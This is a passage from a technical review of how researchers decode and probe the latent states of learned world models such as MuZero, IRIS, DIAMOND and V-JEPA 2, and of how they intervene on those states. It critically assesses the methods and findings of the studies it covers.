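For a model like DreamerV3, a co-trained decoder is the natural choice because it helped form the latent states that the controller relies on. But adding one to a model designed without it can reduce performance. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel's training, success on PushT fell from 96% to 86%. When Zhou and colleagues let the decoder's errors train DINO-WM's dynamics, with the encoder still frozen, success on the same task fell from 92% to 80%.

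These differences are not large compared with the noise in such tests (Maes and colleagues report a spread of 7.5 points for the version with the extra loss), but they go in the same direction. Maes and colleagues suggest that reconstruction makes the latent state hold visual details that control does not need. If so, an image decoded from the retrained model may contain details that the original model discarded.

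A post hoc decoder avoids this problem and is usually the better choice for checking a finished model. If the decoder draws a moving object in the right place on held-out frames, the object's position must be recoverable from the latent state. But the decoder can store things that are the same in every frame, such as a fixed wall, in its own weights and draw them even if the latent state contains nothing about them.

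A missing detail is harder to interpret, because the decoder may have failed to extract it. Trying another extraction method can help check this. Maes and colleagues' decoded images lost the angle of the robot arm's tip, and a nonlinear probe also predicted it poorly, with a correlation of 0.21 between predicted and true values, compared with 0.998 for the tip's position. LeWorldModel's latent state therefore probably contains little usable information about the angle, so a better decoder probably would not recover it.

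## What did decoding show about MuZero, which was not trained to predict observations?

LeWorldModel is trained to bring each predicted latent state close to the encoding of the next frame, so a decoder fitted to encoded frames has a fair chance of working on predicted states too. MuZero's training doesn't compare predicted states with encodings of later observations, so it was unclear whether those states represented a board or a screen at all.

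### What the training asks for

MuZero consists of three networks: an encoder, latent dynamics that also return a reward $r$, and a prediction network that computes a value $v$ and a policy $p$ from any latent state. In training, the program encodes one position from a recorded game and then applies the next five recorded moves. If $(k)$ marks a quantity computed after $k$ predicted steps, the loss is

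$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^{(k)}) + \ell^v(y_{t+k}, v_t^{(k)}) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^{(k)})$$

plus a penalty on large weights. (The reward term starts at $k=1$.) Here $u$ is the reward the player received. In board games, $y$ is the final result, and in Atari games it is the reward over the next few steps plus an estimate of what follows. The policy target $\pi$ is the share of visits that each move received in MuZero's search. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the transition from one latent state to the next has no target of its own.

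Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a loss of this kind can pin down. Their definition uses the Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives every state a number, the update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,]$$

A model's update for a policy and a function $v$ is the expected reward for the policy's next action plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v$ of the state that action leads to. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pair of a policy and a function from those sets.

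Suppose Black opens a game of Go near the top left corner, but a model puts the stone near the top right. The two positions are mirror images with the same value, so a test of values alone would miss the mistake. A test of White's best replies would catch it, because the model would place them on the wrong side of the board. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. If an environment has 10 states and 2 actions, 180 free numbers describe its transitions. A bound proved by Grimm and colleagues implies that correct updates for two independent policies and five independent functions leave at most 100 of those numbers undetermined, and that ten functions leave none. Go has far too many positions for training to come close to determining every transition. Still, MuZero's loss covers many policies and functions, and Grimm and colleagues suggest that this may be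 why it did better than earlier value-equivalent models.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a loss that measures whether the model gives correct long-run values for the policy that collected the data. The result doesn't extend to other policies, which matters because a search has to consider moves that this policy would not play.

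### Two paths that should coincide

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined MuZero's latent states directly. One test case was MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The environment state is two numbers, position and velocity. The latent state had four dimensions, which they projected onto three for plotting.

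The encoder recovered most of the two-dimensional space of positions and velocities, although every training target came from rewards. It bent and stretched that space so that states with low and high values lay far apart. De Vries and colleagues then plotted two latent paths for one successful drive. They made the first by encoding every observation, and the second by encoding only the first observation and letting the latent dynamics predict the later states from the same actions. The paths should have coincided, but the predicted one ran through a completely different region of the latent space. Repeated experiments gave the same result.

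*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this can happen, using a simpler problem. It analyses a MuZero-style method for linear systems with quadratic costs. For the spring from earlier, with a cost of $q^2 + v^2$, rotating a predicted state $(q, v)$ by any angle leaves its cost unchanged. A model that learns only from the cost one step ahead can therefore learn an encoder and latent dynamics that use different coordinates, which Tian and colleagues call coordinate misalignment. Their method needs an extra step that fits a matrix to align the two.

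They add that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead. The model has to apply its dynamics to the turned state, where the next push acts in the wrong direction and makes the later predicted costs wrong. But the MountainCar agents were trained on three-step rollouts, and their paths still separated. Either three steps were not enough, or misalignment does not fully explain the separation.

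The predicted latent states may still have been right even though they were in an unexpected part of the latent space. De Vries and colleagues also "blindfolded" their agents, giving them new observations only at intervals, so they had to rely on the latent dynamics in between. All versions, including plain MuZero, still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, so the predicted latent states must have held enough information to control the car.

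If a post hoc decoder was trained only on encoded observations and not on latent states produced by the dynamics model, a bad image would be weak evidence about the dynamics.

De Vries and colleagues tried two extra loss terms to bring the paths together:

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+k} - \mathrm{sg}(z_{t+k}) \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert d(\hat z_{t+k}) - x_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

The first, a consistency term, pulls predicted latent states towards encoded observations. The second trains a decoder on the predicted latent states and uses its errors to train the dynamics model too. Both reduced the gap, but the consistency term reduced it more. On MountainCar, where the only reward comes at the goal, both also sped up learning, though all versions performed equally well in the end. On cart-pole balancing, which rewards every step, neither helped. In the blindfold test, one agent with the consistency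 term still solved MountainCar with 200 steps between observations, but de Vries and colleagues ran that test only once.

### Decoded predictions in five games

*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, by Guei, Ju and colleagues, has the most detailed analysis of MuZero's decoded predictions. It covers five games: Go on a 9 by 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15 by 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The models were much smaller than the original, with two or three blocks in the main network instead of 16. Their training searches were also smaller, with 16 or 18 simulations per move instead of 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. The results may therefore not all carry over to the full-size program.

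Guei and colleagues trained a decoder together with each model, on encoded latent states and on predictions up to five steps ahead. They weighted the decoder's loss at 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games, whose images are more complex. Only the Atari models had a consistency term.

The decoder had no uniform effect on playing strength:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
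| Go (Elo rating) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout (average score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (average score) | 4529 | 3733 |
| Pong (average score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The Elo ratings come from 200 games against the version without a decoder, and a lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about 62% of them. In the Atari games, the version without a decoder kept the consistency term, so neither column gives results for plain MuZero.

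Guei and colleagues then decoded latent states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 predicted steps. In both board games, the stones were still clear after a few steps but blurry by 20. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner and mostly affected small or moving things: the paddle and bricks in Breakout, Pacman and the ghosts, the ball in Pong, and the digits of the score.

Some of these errors do not come from the dynamics. Guei and colleagues also decoded latent states encoded from the actual later frames, which involve no prediction. Some of the decoded Gomoku boards had faint stones in the wrong places. In Ms. Pacman none of the moving objects were clear, and in Breakout the ball was missing. An agent that averages 359 points in Breakout must have some information about where the ball is, so the decoder probably failed to extract it, perhaps because a pixel loss gives little weight to such a small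 object.

The decoder also did worse on less familiar positions from the beginning of training, when the program played differently. In the decoded images, blurry stones appeared on the boards, and bricks, ghosts and balls disappeared from the screens.

To compare whole games, Guei and colleagues projected the true and decoded observations onto their main directions of variation. In the board games, the decoded path stayed close to the true one even when the model had predicted everything from the opening position. In the Atari games, it stayed close for predictions five steps ahead but not for predictions from the start of the game, possibly because training covers only five steps.

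Guei and colleagues conclude that the board-game models learned the rules, which goes a little further than the evidence, because the rollout receives the recorded moves as input, and most moves in Go and all moves in Gomoku only add a stone to the board. Captures in Go are a harder test. If a decoded board wrongly keeps one captured stone, the error may not show up in a projection or in the mean squared errors that Guei and colleagues report, but a point-by-point check with a game engine would find it.

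### Would plain MuZero look the same?

Because the decoder's errors shaped these latent states, the images might show information that the original MuZero discards.

Guei and colleagues trained eight versions of MuZero each for Go and Breakout, varying the decoder's weight and switching the consistency term on or off. Playing strength showed no trend across these versions. Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 and Breakout scores from 331 to 384, with high and low results at both large and small weights.

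This answers the worry that the decoder damages play, but equally strong players can have different latent states. In Breakout, a version with a decoder weight of 15 and the consistency term averaged 382 points, although decoded screens at that weight were mostly wrong. At a weight of 25, the average was 359 and the screens were much better. So good play did not depend on latent states that the decoder could draw. (The weight also scales the decoder's own updates, so at 15 the decoder may simply have learned less.)

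The evidence for Go is more reassuring. The decoded boards were clear at every weight, even 0.1, and the version trained at 0.1 had the highest rating. The only errors at low weights were misplaced stones around a ko, a position where two players could recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it. If such a low weight is enough, the latent state probably holds most of the board anyway, which makes sense because nearly every stone in Go can affect the choice of move.

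However, all sixteen versions had some decoder loss. A direct test would be to train MuZero without one, freeze it, and then fit a decoder to its latent states. Given what de Vries and colleagues found, that decoder might have to be trained on predicted latent states as well as encoded ones, but it could then learn to correct the model's errors instead of showing them. One could at least compare a decoder trained on encoded states with one trained on predicted states.

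### Impossible boards in the search tree

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of moves down the tree from the current position, adds one new latent state at the end and uses its predicted value to update the estimates for the moves that led there. AlphaZero uses a game engine to keep its search tree within the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero's search excludes illegal moves only at the current position. Further down the tree, it can place a stone on an occupied point or continue playing after someone has won.

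Guei and colleagues decoded such a tree in Gomoku. The decoded boards were accurate for legal positions and blurry for impossible ones, which either had a stone placed on an occupied point or came after the end of the game. No recorded game contains such positions, so neither the decoder nor the latent dynamics had learned to handle them, and the blur could come from either. Blur might still indicate that a search has reached impossible positions, but one tree is not enough to tell how reliably.

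The predicted values were more reliable than the decoded images. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, but the predicted value still favoured Black, both there and further down the branch. Guei and colleagues checked this in 500 games by predicting each game from its first position to 100 steps past its end. The values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end.

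Guei and colleagues found this surprising, but Schrittwieser and colleagues had trained the original MuZero to do something similar. That training treats the end of a game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to repeat the final result. If Guei and colleagues' software does the same, the only surprise is that the effect lasts for ten steps when training covers five. Positions past the end are common in the search tree, and their share grows as the game nears its end and as the search gets larger.

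### Why do the errors not ruin its play?

Guei and colleagues' explanation is that the search averages many values. It rates a move $i$ by the mean of all $n_i$ values it has collected in the branch below that move. If the move is really worth $\mu_i$ and each value has an error $\delta$, the mean is

$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \delta_{i,j}$$

Value errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 sum to zero, so the move gets the right rating even though every value was wrong. The standard proof that tree search finds the best move still applies if the mean error goes to zero as the search grows.

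The argument assumes that individual errors grow with the number of predicted steps and that the mean error shrinks as the search averages more values. To test this, Guei and colleagues averaged 1, 15 or 30 consecutive predicted values along recorded games and compared each average with the average value for the encoded positions. In Go, longer averages had much smaller errors, which fits both assumptions. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2, and averages of 15 and 30 gave nearly the same result, but Gomoku games last only 30 to 40 moves, so few averages of 30 were complete. In Pong, averaging made no difference. The predicted values seem to be consistently too high or consistently too low by a limited amount, which contradicts the second assumption.

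An error that affects all moves equally does no harm. Suppose a good move is worth 0.5 and a bad one 0.4. If the model overrates both by 0.2, the search still picks the good move. If it overrates only the bad one, the search compares 0.6 with 0.5 and picks the bad move, and running more simulations only reinforces the wrong choice. The search also keeps returning to branches with high estimates, so it tends to collect overestimates. The test along recorded games cannot detect this, because it includes only moves that the program played.

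He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured without a decoder how well MuZero's model predicted the total reward for a sequence of actions in cart-pole balancing, a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and Breakout. Even when MuZero's own policy chose the actions, the error grew with the number of steps, within the range that training had covered. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data. Its predictions were worse for sequences of actions that the policy was less likely to choose.

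He and colleagues then tested the model without MuZero's policy and value networks. Normally the policy network suggests which moves to try, and the value network rates the positions at the ends of the branches. The researchers instead gave all moves equal weight and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent on the cart-pole, though far less well than the same search with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Results improved when they restored the policy network's suggestions. Measurements on the cart-pole showed that this was partly because the suggestions kept the search on sequences that the model predicted more accurately.

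So MuZero may play well partly because its search rarely applies the model to unfamiliar moves. Guei and colleagues' explanation could also be true, since averaging could reduce whatever errors remain.

The two explanations can be compared in very large searches. When Guei and colleagues increased the number of simulations, play improved in Go and Gomoku and stayed the same in Pong, where the agent's score was already close to the maximum. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a milder version of this contrast in the original MuZero, which had no decoder. In Go, MuZero played about as well as a search that used the true rules, even with 100 times the thinking time used in training. In Atari, scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations and then dropped slightly.

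Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors eventually harm the search. He and colleagues' results point to another possible cause. At each step down the tree, MuZero picks the action with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where $Q$ is the mean value so far, $P$ the policy network's suggestion, $N$ the number of visits to the position, $n(a)$ the number of visits to the action, and $c$ a factor that changes slowly. For an untried action with a suggestion of 1%, the second term is $0.07c$ after 50 visits but $0.71c$ after 5,000. A large search therefore tries many actions that the program would hardly ever take, and those are the ones the model predicts worst. Guei and colleagues measured the averaged errors only in Go, Gomoku and Pong, so for the two games in which large searches fail, there is no evidence yet on whether averaging stops working or the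 search strays too far from familiar play.

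## How is a latent state translated into physical quantities, and does the model use them?

MuZero's decoder often failed to draw the ball in Breakout. A probe trained only to predict the ball's horizontal position avoids this problem, because every training error is an error in that position. The probe also outputs a number that can be used directly in an equation, whereas someone would first have to measure the ball's position in a decoded image.

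### Fitting a probe

The steps are the same as for a post hoc decoder: freeze the world model, encode recorded episodes, train on some whole episodes and test on others. But each latent state $z_i$ is paired with a measured quantity $y_i$ instead of a frame. The measurement can come from a simulator, a sensor or a game console's memory. A final step repeats the procedure with shuffled targets for comparison.

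A linear probe is a weighted sum of the latent coordinates, $w^\top z + b$. Ridge regression, a common way to fit one, chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top z_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small, which matters when the latent state has many coordinates but there are few frames. A nonlinear probe is usually a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two hidden layers. For a concept such as "this video is physically impossible", the probe outputs a probability instead of a quantity.

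For the spring with latent coordinates $z_1 = 2q + v$ and $z_2 = q + v$, two linear probes would find

$$q = z_1 - z_2, \qquad v = 2z_2 - z_1$$

These are the rows of $M^{-1}$, so the probes have recovered from measurements the translation that nobody could have read off the latent dynamics.

The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and a probe that always outputs the average $\bar y$ has an $R^2$ of 0. Probes that do worse than the average have a negative $R^2$. A high $R^2$ can still leave a large error, because the typical error is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ times the quantity's standard deviation. For example, at an $R^2$ of 0.85 the typical error is 39% of the standard deviation.

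As with the PushT decoder, splitting the data by frame instead of by episode can inflate a probe's score. One check is to shuffle the targets, so that each latent state is paired with a measurement from another moment. The R² should then be zero or lower, and a positive score suggests that information has leaked between the training and test sets.

Shuffling labels across all frames can miss a probe that relies on time. If a controller always swings the pole up in the same way, a probe could predict the angle from the number of steps since the start. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where a probe could use a state's position in a sequence. Its control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. For the cart-pole, one would shuffle angles among episodes at the same time step.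 A probe that relied only on time would do equally well after this shuffle, so the real probe has to do better than the probe with shuffled labels.

### How much of the answer comes from the probe?

If a ball's position can be computed from the pixels of a camera frame, it can also be computed from any latent state from which the frame can be recovered. A good score from a powerful enough probe therefore doesn't show that the world model itself has computed the ball's position.

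Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for every word in a sentence. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector. As a control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech labels to each distinct word, so that every occurrence of "cat" had the same arbitrary label. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

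A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised it to 16.6 points and barely changed the accuracy on parts of speech.

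Shuffled targets can't replace a control task of this kind. Even the most powerful probe trained on them will do badly on new episodes, because the true targets there have no connection with the shuffled ones. In a control task, the same words recur in the test set with the same labels, so a probe can do well by memorising them. A cart-pole version could divide the rail into 100 segments, give each a random number, and train the probe to output the number of the cart's segment. A probe that managed this could learn almost any function of the cart's position, so its success on some physical function of position would be weak evidence of what the model had computed.

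Other researchers have criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be too unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe reached 74% on random labels even though other tests had rated it the most selective, and questions whether success on such labels always comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the representation, which gives a worse score to probes that need a complicated rule.

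A linear probe does some computation of its own, though researchers often treat a good linear score as evidence that information is explicit in the representation. If the spring model stores the current position $z_1$ and the next position $z_2$, a linear probe can recover the velocity perfectly as $10(z_2 - z_1)$. Whether that model "represents" velocity depends largely on how we define the word.

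This hardly matters for translating predictions, since the velocity is right either way. A more practical concern is that a powerful probe may learn what usually happens in the recordings and produce plausible values from bad predicted states. For instance, it could learn to always output a sine and cosine whose squares add up to one, and the check on the pole's geometry would then pass whatever the model had predicted. A linear probe is less able to correct predictions in this way.

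### Ball, paddle and score

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each 64 by 64 frame into a 4 by 4 grid of tokens and predicts later tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in steps. Zhang recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, for 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions and scores from the console's memory. The table shows R² for the best layer of each model in Breakout.

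| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled targets | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
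| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Zhang concludes that both models represent the game state approximately linearly. The paddle and score results add little support, because a linear probe reads both almost perfectly from the raw pixels, so the conclusion depends mostly on the ball. An R² of 0.58 for the ball's vertical position means a typical error of 65% of the standard deviation, which is too large to check whether the ball flies straight between bounces. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes did much better, with an R² for the ball of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

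The pixel baseline for the ball is suspiciously bad. If a lone ball moves across a fixed background, a linear probe can find its horizontal position by multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number, adding the results and rescaling. Breakout's disappearing bricks complicate this, but they don't explain a score further below zero than the one for shuffled targets. Five-fold cross-validation left only 8,000 frames for each fit of the pixel probe, which had 12,288 inputs, so it probably overfitted. Using more frames or a stronger ridge penalty would show how much easier the models' training made it to find the ball. Zhang also doesn't state whether the folds kept each episode's frames together.

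Zhang's comparison of layers suggests that the dynamics in IRIS add little to how well the ball's position can be decoded. The horizontal position can be decoded from the encoder alone with an R² of 0.83, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85. The small gain makes sense because the ball is visible in the current frame. These scores are therefore mainly evidence about the encoder. Testing the dynamics requires probing predicted latent states, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did for the cart-pole.

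In DIAMOND, how well a linear probe recovers the ball's position depends heavily on the layer. Linear probes fail in the early layers, reach an R² of 0.81 at the narrowest point of the network, and fail again in a later layer, with an R² of −0.27. A nonlinear probe on that later layer scores 0.91, so the position is still encoded there, but not in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

### At what depth does physics become readable?

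Two studies of larger video models reached different conclusions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2, a JEPA that Meta trained on video, and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a clip. It studied only the encoders, which take video but not actions as input, so these are world models in the looser sense of the term.

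One test used pairs of video clips from IntPhys that match except that something impossible happens in one of them, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, a linear probe's accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, then jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It was highest in the middle third and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar pattern, but the smaller ones had no reliable jump.

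Joseph and colleagues also made 392 clips of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Linear probes could read the speed from the first layers, but they could read the direction reliably only from about a third of the way through. Before that point, information about direction was scattered over the patches into which the encoder divides a frame. After it, a probe could read the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half.

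The second study, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026), found physical information weakest in the early layers and most accessible at middle to late depth. It compared several versions of V-JEPA and VideoMAE and the video generator LTX-Video, using two newer collections of possible and impossible clips. IntPhys2 groups its clips into scenes of four, and a model gets credit for a scene only if the probe rates both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) has pairs of similar clips, and the probe must classify both clips in a pair correctly.

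Part of the disagreement comes from comparing the depth where the information first appears with the depth where it is strongest. Punzo and colleagues probed each network at only four depths (25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), which is too coarse to locate a jump. Their results for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys2 are consistent with a jump at one third of the depth. A nonlinear probe got 16% of the scenes right at 25% depth, about what random ratings would get (one in six), and 54% at 75% depth.

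How early a probe succeeds also depends on the task. On MVP, the same kind of probe got 52% of pairs right at a quarter of V-JEPA 2's depth, compared with about 25% from guessing each clip separately. So the early layers contain something that helps with MVP but not with IntPhys2. Joseph and colleagues found a jump at one third of the depth for detecting shuffled frames, but not for counting objects or recognising everyday actions. They conclude that the jump is specific to tasks that depend on the order of events over the whole clip.

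For some clips in IntPhys2, the probes seem not to need the order of the frames. Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of each clip and tested the probes again. For V-JEPA 2.1, two of the three kinds of probe scored exactly the same as before, although both did much worse when a single frame was repeated. On MVP, shuffling lowered every score by 8 to 49 points.

The type of probe strongly affects the scores. With the V-JEPA models on MVP, linear probes got 43% to 48% of pairs right, MLPs got 72% to 88%, and attentive probes, which use all patches and moments instead of their average, got 93% to 95%. As a control, Punzo and colleagues trained the attentive probes on random labels, and the scores collapsed. This helps rule out leakage between the training and test sets. Punzo and colleagues take it as evidence that the good scores don't come from the probe's capacity alone, but the test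 scenes were new, so a probe of any capacity would have scored poorly after training on random labels.

Probe type alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, however, because both studies used linear and attentive probes and still conflict over the last layers of V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues found that accuracy fell there at every model size. Punzo and colleagues found that the last layer was the best of the four depths in five of six combinations of task and probe. This ranking is weak evidence on IntPhys2, because the test set has only 51 scenes and repeated runs with the attentive probe had a standard deviation of 12 points. The evidence is stronger on MVP, which has 989 test pairs and much steadier scores. Probing every layer on both studies' tasks with the same scoring would resolve the disagreement.

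The ranking of layers can change with the measure. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

The last layers matter for decoding because a JEPA's dynamics normally work with the encoder's final output. Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on each layer of the smallest V-JEPA 2 they tested, and those trained on middle layers best distinguished possible from impossible events. If this holds more widely, physical information may be less accessible in the final output that a world model is built on than in the encoder's middle layers.

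### What happens when the latent state is changed?

A probe can read a quantity that the model never uses. To test whether the dynamics depend on it, researchers edit the latent state to change the quantity's value, run the dynamics, and compare the new prediction with what the domain requires.

In the spring example, position 1 and velocity 0 correspond to the latent state $(2, 1)$. Changing the velocity to 1 should change the latent state to $(3, 2)$. The latent dynamics take $(3, 2)$ to $(3.1, 2.0)$, which the probes translate into position 1.1 and velocity 0.9. The textbook equation gives the same values, so the model uses velocity correctly, at least in this case.

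Many studies change a decoded quantity by moving the latent state along the probe's own weights, but this can change other quantities too. The velocity probe's weights are $(-1, 2)$. Adding a fifth of this vector to $(2, 1)$ gives $(1.8, 1.4)$, and the velocity probe outputs 1 as intended. But the position drops from 1 to 0.4, and the next predicted position is 0.5. Someone who thought that only the velocity had changed would expect 1.1 and conclude that the model's dynamics were wrong. The direction that changes velocity alone is $(1, 1)$, a column of $M$. With two coordinates, inverting both probes together gives this column. With hundreds of coordinates, many changes give the desired probe outputs, and most of them may lead to latent states that no observation would produce.

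Such experiments follow the example of work on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that probes could recover the board from its activations, although it was never given the board as input. They then edited the activations until the probe decoded a disc of the opposite colour on one square. This changes which moves are legal, and the transformer's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. The result is strong evidence that the transformer uses the decoded board, because the rules determine in advance which moves should appear and disappear.

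Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to decode whether Othello discs were black or white. Later the same year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work if the target is "the current player's disc" or "the opponent's disc" instead. (Zhang mistakenly describes the first result as linear and the second study as being about chess.) A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong concept, even when the model's encoding is simple.

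Zhang used a less demanding intervention, shifting the activations of one IRIS layer by an amount $\alpha$ along the direction given by a probe's weights. Zhang then measured the change in the predicted tokens with the KL divergence. For the ball and the paddle in Breakout, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and the divergence was about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions.

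However, this figure provides almost no evidence about the directions. For small changes to a smooth network, the KL divergence grows with the square of $\alpha$ along any direction that affects the output. If $|\alpha|$ takes evenly spaced values starting from zero, its correlation with its own square is about 0.97. A random direction would probably have produced the same figure, but Zhang doesn't report testing one. The effect also differed greatly between objects, with a divergence at $\alpha = 40$ of 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. A better test would be to decode the predicted tokens and check whether the ball had moved to the position set by the edit.

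Zhang also replaced whole tokens, one at a time. The token for the corner of the screen that contains the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. This shows that the transformer's predictions depend on that part of the screen, but not which quantity there they depend on.

### Ablation and steering in video models

Joseph and colleagues instead intervened on attention, the mechanism transformers use to pass information between patches. In the layers about a third of the way through the network, they cut the attention between patches that were close together in space or time, then measured what the probes could still decode.

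| Attention removed in V-JEPA 2 | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Recognising objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in both, with shorter ranges | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The last column shows that these cuts did not disable the whole network, though wider cuts also damaged object recognition. In the first two columns, removing attention to nearby moments left direction fairly readable but reduced the judgement of impossible events to chance. The combined cut made direction almost unreadable, but the judgement stayed above chance. Both tasks seem to need local attention, but the judgement doesn't seem to rely on the direction variable that the probe reads.

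Comparing the probes' weights gives a similar result. The space of directions that encode motion overlaps with the space for impossible events no more than two random spaces of the same sizes would. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against an internal physics engine that computes a velocity once and reuses it. But the two sets of probes were trained on very different videos, which could explain some of the separation.

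They also tried to change the encoded direction of motion. Moving the activations along one probe's weights had almost no effect, because the network encodes direction many times over. They repeatedly removed the part of the activations that a probe relied on and trained a new probe on the rest, and direction stayed readable until they had removed about 40 to 50 independent features. So they used 20 probes to change many of these features at once, aiming for a direction of 90 degrees. This reduced the average distance from the target from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees, as measured by a separate probe trained on other clips.

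Using a separate probe guards against an edit that changes only the output of the probe used to design it. But the separate probe still read the same layer. The experiment shows how to rewrite the encoded direction, but it doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2 would then predict a ball moving in the new direction.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, omitted this safeguard. Alam trained a probe on VideoMAE to separate possible from impossible clips, added a multiple of its weights to the activations, and measured the effect with the same probe. If the added vector has length $\alpha$, the probe's output before conversion to a probability becomes

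$$w^\top\!\left(z + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = w^\top z + b + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

A positive $\alpha$ must raise the output, whatever the weights mean. Alam reports that the probability of "impossible" went to 1 for $\alpha = 5$ and to 0 for $\alpha = -5$, but this follows from the formula once $|\alpha|$ is large enough.

Alam also added the vector at each of the other layers. Adding it at earlier layers changed the probe's output, and adding it at later ones had no effect. Alam takes this as evidence that the model's physics is located at or before the probed layer. But the probe was on layer 5, and changes at later layers could not have affected it because information flows only forward through the network.

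The probe was weak. Its best cross-validation accuracy was 70.1%, at layer 5, compared with 69.8% at the first layer, and it classified about 75% of the test clips as impossible when only half were. A decoder or predictor attached to the later layers could test whether the added vector changes anything besides the probe's output.

### What a failed intervention means

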